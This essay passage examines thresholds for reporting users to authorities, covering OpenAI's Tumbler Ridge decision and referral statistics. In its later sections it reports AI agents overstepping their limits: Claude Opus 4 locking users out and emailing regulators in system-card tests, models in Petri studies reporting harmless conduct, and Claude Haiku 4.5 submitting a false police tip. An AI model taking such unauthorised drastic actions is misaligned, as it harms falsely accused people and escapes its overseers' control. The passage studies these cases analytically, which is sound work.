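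The rule from You and colleagues worked just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence in each answer. The gain therefore came from applying the costs properly, rather than from knowing which answers were likely to be wrong. An average is enough for a quiz, but a bank that relied on one would treat all payments of the same size alike. The bank should check that the agent's probabilities distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones better than its existing detector does.

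#### When training works better

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study in which models trained for a specific penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. But a single model trained to handle many penalties responded only weakly to changes in them. A bank's costs vary with the payment amount, so it would need either many models or a way to make one model respond more strongly to changes in the penalty.

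Fine-tuning has another drawback. You et al. found that it reduced the points models lost through poor choices by 59% to 87%, but made their choices less consistent between situations with the same expected score. A bank's agent could therefore hold one customer's payment and release another's when the risks and costs are equal. A fixed rule treats cases with equal probabilities and costs the same way, and the bank can change a cost without retraining a model.

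The rule controls only the actions that have to pass through it. If the agent can send emails or call the payment system directly, it can act on its own judgement, for example by contacting the authorities. The bank should therefore give the agent tools for investigating a case, and let only the software that applies the rule place a hold or close an account.

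## When an AI company or its model reports someone to the authorities

A wrong report to the police is harder to undo than a wrongly held payment, which a bank can release. A company that wrongly reports someone for planning violence can send the police a correction, but by then officers may have searched a home or made an arrest. Failing to report a real threat can lead to deaths, but very few of the people who describe violence to a chatbot go on to commit any.

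### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of the victims were schoolchildren aged 12 or 13. OpenAI had banned her from its chatbot, ChatGPT, eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not report her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company's test for reporting a user was whether the case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm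 to others.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The software had found the account and passed it to people as intended, and the dispute was about the threshold for contacting the police.

The attack came eight months after the flag, so OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent. But imminence is a poor test of how likely an attack is, and a company with months to spare can wait for better evidence if it keeps looking. OpenAI decided that its evidence was too weak to report, but it also banned the account, which cut off its main source of further evidence. The user also had a second account, which O'Leary wrote that the company discovered only after her name became public.

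### The looser standard and the law

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She wrote that some of this work was done several months before her letter of 26 February, so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its standard before the killings. Either nobody rechecked the accounts it had already banned, or the search missed this one. A company that lowers its threshold should look again at recent cases that fell just short of the old one. This takes little extra work because reviewers have already read them.

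The official wording has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still gives the test for notifying the police as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But reviewers now need a different amount of evidence to conclude that a case meets the test, and outsiders can't see how much.

As of April, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) explains that American law lets a company voluntarily disclose a user's data in an emergency, but the law sets no standard for when it should. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code, according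 to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge how strong the evidence was in June 2025. An American journalist revealed some of the conversations in September (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*), but the province says OpenAI refused to share the chat history with it (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The killings alone don't prove that the threshold was too high, since any threshold above zero will miss some attackers. It would help to know how many other users had written similar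 things and harmed nobody.

### How many innocent people a lower standard would refer

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a year, and one in a million of them, 500 people, discuss an attack they will attempt. Under a strict standard, the company refers 20% of these attackers to the police, along with one in a million of its other users. Under a looser standard, it refers 60% of the attackers and 20 in a million of the others. These rates are invented, because no company has published real ones. The table also gives the results if attackers are ten times rarer or ten times more common.

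| Attackers among users | Strict standard: attackers referred | Strict standard: innocent users referred | Looser standard: attackers referred | Looser standard: innocent users referred | Extra innocent users per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (50) | 10 | 500 | 30 | 10,000 | 475 |
| 1 in 1 million (500) | 100 | 500 | 300 | 10,000 | 48 |
| 1 in 100,000 (5,000) | 1,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

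In the middle row, precision falls from 17% under the strict standard to 3% under the looser one. Of the people flagged only under the looser standard, about 2% are attackers.

A 2% chance of a murder may still justify a report. Suppose the police prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. The looser standard then prevents 60 attacks a year instead of 20, and the company refers about 240 more innocent people for each extra attack prevented. If an officer rings each of them and closes the file, most people would probably accept that tradeoff. But suppose the police jail 5% of them for 54 days, as long as police in Brazil held a man after a report from OpenAI (see below). Innocent people would then spend a total of about 640 days in custody for each extra attack prevented. The right threshold for a referral therefore depends heavily on how the police respond, which the company doesn't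 control.

The looser standard also sends the police 17 times as many reports. If they then investigated each report less thoroughly and prevented fewer than one in 15 of the attacks reported to them, the looser standard would prevent fewer attacks than the strict one. Banks cause the same problem when they report too many customers for money laundering, and a calibrated probability on each report would help in both cases.

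The company's reviewers also have limited capacity. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. In the example, a looser standard would catch 60% of attackers only if reviewers read the attackers' conversations in time.

### More than 200 referrals

According to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If OpenAI had 500 million users, that would be about one referral per 2.5 million users for the quarter. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not publish how many led to arrests, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

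OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. If that rate continued, OpenAI now volunteers information about possible violence roughly 14 times as often as governments make emergency requests. The company also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material over the same six months. A file of such material is usually evidence of a crime in itself, whereas a violent message may be fiction, anger or a plan. The page has no count of violence referrals.

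Two cases have become public in some detail. In the first, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises USA Today's reporting. OpenAI's report led the police to separate evidence, which is much stronger than a second alert about the same ChatGPT messages.

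In the second case, Brazilian police accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. After 54 days in custody, he was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The Florida records also lacked the replies. Replies matter because a user who writes about killing someone may be working on a thriller that the chatbot had just agreed to help with. OpenAI could make its referrals more reliable by including both sides of the conversation.

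We can't tell from either case whether anyone would have died. When the police prevent an attack, the record looks much like that of someone who would never have carried out the threat, just as we can't tell from a blocked payment whether it was fraudulent. Withholding a random 5% of referrals to measure this would be unethical. OpenAI could still publish how often the police found separate evidence, such as a weapon or a message to the intended victim. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing account bans or referral counts by country.

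### For and against earlier reports

People who want companies to report earlier can argue that police at Tumbler Ridge might have combined a report from OpenAI with what they already knew about the shooter. She had a history of mental-health contacts with them, according to the Associated Press, and they could have visited her home. Two weak signals from different sources can justify a step that neither justifies alone. Those earlier contacts hadn't prevented the attack, though, so British Columbia's claim about a single telephone call is plausible but unproven.

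Therapists have faced the same choice for decades. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company knows less than a therapist because it hasn't met the user, but it can sometimes read months of the user's messages.

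Privacy is the most obvious objection. Automated systems scan everyone's conversations to find one attacker, and staff read some of the most personal ones. Police visits can also be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental-health crisis. Roughly one in five people in the Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States had shown signs of mental illness. According to APPSO, OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, which avoids some of these encounters, but people who threaten others are often in distress too.

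APPSO also warns that users who fear being reported may censor themselves, so that nobody learns of a risk until it is too late. Some evidence for this comes from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared American states before and after they passed laws like the *Tarasoff* rule, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. This may be because patients stay silent and therapists avoid dangerous patients. It is one statistical study, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, but the effect could easily be large enough to matter here. If the looser standard in the example led two-thirds of attackers to stop mentioning their plans, it would catch 100 of them, the same number as a strict standard that silenced nobody, and refer 20 times as many innocent people.

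The case for a looser reporting standard than OpenAI used in June 2025 seems fairly strong, at least where experienced staff have read the conversations and several of them want to report. The case is much weaker for users flagged only by software. For those users, a company can take a step short of a report, such as ending the chat, suggesting a crisis line or watching the account more closely.

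Other companies face the same decision with even less public guidance. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A company has an obvious reason to set a low threshold for threats against its own chief executive, so it would be better to have written the standard down beforehand.

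### When the model reports someone itself

In all these cases, people at the company made the final decision, but an AI agent with access to email can report someone without their approval. Anthropic described this behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which reports its tests of the model. The testers gave the model access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", and put it in invented situations in which its users were doing something seriously wrong. The model frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists or law enforcement.

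In one example, Claude worked for a fictional drug company and found signs that managers planned to falsify safety data from a clinical trial. Its instructions were to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. It tried to email a list of the evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector general. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had behaved similarly but less readily, and warned that the behaviour could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

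The instructions practically invited the model to act, so these tests are poor evidence of how often it would report someone in ordinary use. They do show how hard the judgement is. The drug company didn't exist, so the email would have been a false report if it had reached the regulator, however sound the model's reasoning. Developers, security testers and novelists give models convincing evidence of crimes that never happened, so a large share of the most blatant cases a model sees may be invented.

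Later studies looked at what makes models report. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues staged various kinds of misconduct and counted how often agents told outsiders without being asked. The rate varied widely between model families. Telling the agent to act morally raised it substantially, while giving the agent a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it.

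An instruction to act morally could reasonably change how an agent weighs the two errors. But a longer task doesn't make a fraud less likely or less harmful, so an agent that applied an action threshold would report the same evidence at the same rate however long its task was. These agents seem to respond to how prominent reporting is among their possible next actions.

Anthropic found a more worrying pattern when it released Petri, a tool for testing models automatically, in October 2025. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that the scenario made explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that the models were following a typical whistleblowing story more than trying to prevent harm. A secret memo and a worried employee may be enough to prompt a report. All the models in these studies are at least a year old.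 Newer ones may well judge better, but a developer would have to show that by testing them on innocent cases as well as guilty ones.

Even a very good agent is dangerous at scale. If a model carries out ten million tasks a day and wrongly reports someone in one of every million, it makes ten false accusations a day, or 3,650 a year.

### Why Anthropic tells Claude not to

Anthropic now asks Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for the time being. The company explains why in Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to think and behave. It accepts that such reports could be right in principle if the misconduct is severe and other options have failed. But it thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would be serious, and that society has no arrangements for handling unauthorised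 reports from an AI.

Claude may still object, suggest an alternative or refuse to continue. If someone with the authority to do so has set up a channel for reporting concerns, Claude may also use it. A bank could therefore let Claude send suspicious cases to its compliance team, which would decide whether to file a report. This fits the design at the end of the previous section, in which the agent investigates and something else controls the action.

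The first two reasons correspond to parts of the cost rule. Poor judgement means the model's probability is unreliable, and a serious mistake means the cost of a wrongful report is high. The constitution also describes features of Claude's situation that make both problems worse. Claude often can't check what it is told or take time to consult a colleague, and people may deliberately deceive it. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so thousands may repeat one copy's mistake. Someone who wanted to harm a rival could plant forged invoices where an agent would find them. If the agent could report fraud on its own, the forger would only have to make the evidence convincing enough to cross its threshold.

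An obvious objection to a ban is that it works like a threshold of 100%. The model won't tell anyone outside, however strong the evidence is and however many lives are at stake. This does the most harm when the people in charge are the wrongdoers, because every authorised channel may lead back to them. If executives are hiding a deadly fault in a medical device, Claude can refuse to write the misleading memo, but they can write it themselves. Anthropic admits that the ban departs from what an exemplary professional might do.

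This is a real drawback, and it will grow as companies give agents more of the work that employees now do. An employee who finds falsified safety data can go to a regulator, and that possibility may deter some executives from falsifying it. If agents replace most of those employees and never report anything, the deterrent weakens.

Even so, the ban seems right for now. An exception for overwhelming evidence would rely on the model to recognise it, and some models couldn't reliably judge evidence about sugar in candy. Mistakes would also affect people who don't know that a model has accused them. No agency has much experience of weighing a model's tip, whereas an agency can question a human whistleblower about what they saw, and the whistleblower risks a career by lying.

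Anthropic could test its first reason. A developer could let a model draft the reports it would have sent, store them where only reviewers can see them, and have people investigate a random sample. This is the trial run described earlier for fraud detectors. If nearly all the drafts proved justified, with few mistaking unusual but innocent conduct for wrongdoing, the case for a narrow exception would be much stronger. The trial would not address the third reason, which depends on regulators and legislators.

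### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. There is no sign that it did so because it suspected anyone. The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and submitting a tip is the natural example for a page that asks for tips.

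A higher action threshold would therefore have made no difference, because the model wasn't comparing any probability with a threshold. A rule against whistleblowing might not have helped either, since the model may not have interpreted the form as a report about a real case. Restricting the tool would have worked, for example by letting the model fill in forms but not send them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action by Claude.

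The tip did little damage. The website had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic describes the impact of all the cases in its report as minimal. The Philadelphia police objected that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information. Both can be right, since the harm was small only because a filter that Anthropic didn't control caught the tip. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned someone it named. If such tips become common, the police will have to filter more strictly and will miss some genuine ones.

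The delay is more troubling, because the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, longer than the Brazilian farmer spent in custody. Finding such a mistake doesn't require judging whether anything looks suspicious, so the search can be simple. A company that tests agents on live websites could check its logs every day for forms sent to police forces, courts and regulators, and tell the recipients the next morning.
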